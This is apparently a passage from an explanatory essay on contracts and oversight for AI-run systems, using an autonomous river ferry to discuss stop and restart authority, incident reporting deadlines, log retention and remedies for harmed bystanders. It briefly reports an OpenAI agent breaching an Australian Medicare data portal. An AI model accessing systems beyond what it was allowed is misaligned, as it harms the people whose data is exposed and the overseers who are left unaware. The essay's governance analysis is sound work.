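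The software should switch to the wider margin before the rain reaches the level at which accuracy gets worse, because a ferry that is 14 metres from a boat cannot be 16 metres away a moment later. It should also wait some minutes before switching back, or the margin will keep changing in showery weather.

The certificates cover only conditions that engineers thought of. If low sun causes large errors and no certificate covers it, the ferry will keep its normal margin. It would also do so in a storm if its rain gauge were faulty.

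### Who can stop the ferry, and who can restart it

Stopping the ferry should be easier than restarting it. The shore supervisor and the automatic checks should be able to stop it immediately. The operator and the maritime authority should be able to suspend the service without first proving that anyone is at fault. According to Will, GSA's June draft let the government suspend a model only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final clause has no such limit.

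A supplier that discovers a serious fault should be able to withdraw its guarantee for that version. The certificate's "approved version" condition would then be false, and the ferry would not start its next crossing. The supplier should not have a remote switch that turns the software off mid-crossing, because the ferry might drift into other boats. The supplier could also use such a switch to pressure the operator in a payment dispute, much as the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might interfere with its use of Claude.

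Before the service restarts, the owner of the failed module should explain the cause and the integrator should check the correction. After an injury, the maritime authority should also have to agree to the restart. In the earlier example, each hour of suspension costs the operator €100, so a supervisor may hesitate to stop the ferry if managers count the lost hours. The contracts should protect anyone who stops the ferry in good faith, even if the alarm proves false.

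### What to agree before an incident

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During such a delay, the affected organisation cannot look for further damage, warn people or preserve its own records.

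GSA's March draft required the contractor to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and then give daily updates until it had resolved the problem. The report had to cover what had happened, which data might be affected, the immediate response, the time needed for a full solution and the steps to prevent a repeat. TechNet accepted 72 hours as workable but wanted the duty limited to clearly defined, significant events, so that firms would not have to report routine anomalies.

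A ferry could make hundreds more crossings with the same fault in 72 hours. The parties could set several deadlines instead: a phone call within an hour if the danger could recur, a written account within a day and a fuller report within three days. Near misses could go into a weekly summary. The supplier should also warn its other customers, since it may be the only party that knows which other ferries run the same version. Firms will report sooner if the contract states that a notice is not an admission of fault.

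The same draft required contractors to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days from a security incident. After a delay like the one in Australia, the 90 days could end before the affected party knew it needed the logs. The period should start when that party receives the notice.

The ferry's logs should include the version of every component, the images and radar data from several minutes before and after the event, each position and command the software produced, the alarms, and the supervisor's actions. For AI agents, the final US clause requires a summary of recorded steps, such as the sources an agent retrieved and the model that handled each request. Zava notes that the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Investigators can use it to establish what the agent did, but should be careful about using it to explain why.

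The logs could harm each party's interests, so none of them should hold the only copy. An assessor could keep a fingerprint of each day's records to reveal later alterations. The contract also has to suspend any duty to delete data. The US clause normally requires contractors to delete government data permanently when a contract ends, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that a lawsuit or regulation may require them to keep it.

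Besides reading documents, investigators may want to replay the recorded images through the software that was running, which is impossible if the supplier has deleted that version. A hosted model can become unavailable within weeks. If the radio model left out a warning in October and its provider retired it on 30 November, nobody outside the provider could rerun it in January. The provider should agree to keep an archived copy and run it for investigators on request.

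Investigators also need to interview engineers, who may say little if their answers could support a claim against their employer. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety, not to establish blame or liability. The ferry's parties could give an assessor a similar role by contract, but a court could still order disclosure of the assessor's findings.

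### A route to remedy for people outside the contracts

A kayaker nearly hit by the ferry probably does not know which company's software was responsible, and the companies may struggle to find out too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) explains that AI supply chains often lack the separable parts and backups that help other industries isolate a fault. One system's output may also become another's input or training data, which makes errors harder to trace.

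They distinguish four responses to harm, which could work on the river as follows:

- Recourse stops the harm. A phone number on the ferry and at each landing stage reaches a supervisor who can halt the service.
- Repair corrects it. The operator replaces a damaged kayak, and the supplier corrects the fault.
- Reparation compensates people. An injured kayaker claims from the operator's insurer, as under the UK law on automated vehicles.
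- Prevention keeps the harm from occurring. The authority passes reports of near misses to other towns with similar ferries.

Hopkins and colleagues use a healthcare example to examine how a party's power and position in the supply chain affect which of these responses it can get. Kayakers have very little power, so the operator should accept every complaint, whichever component is involved, and answer by a fixed date. The maritime authority should receive a copy, because the operator may prefer to treat a near miss as the kayaker's mistake. If the operator normally deletes recordings after 30 days, a complaint should automatically stop the deletion so that the footage is available to investigators.
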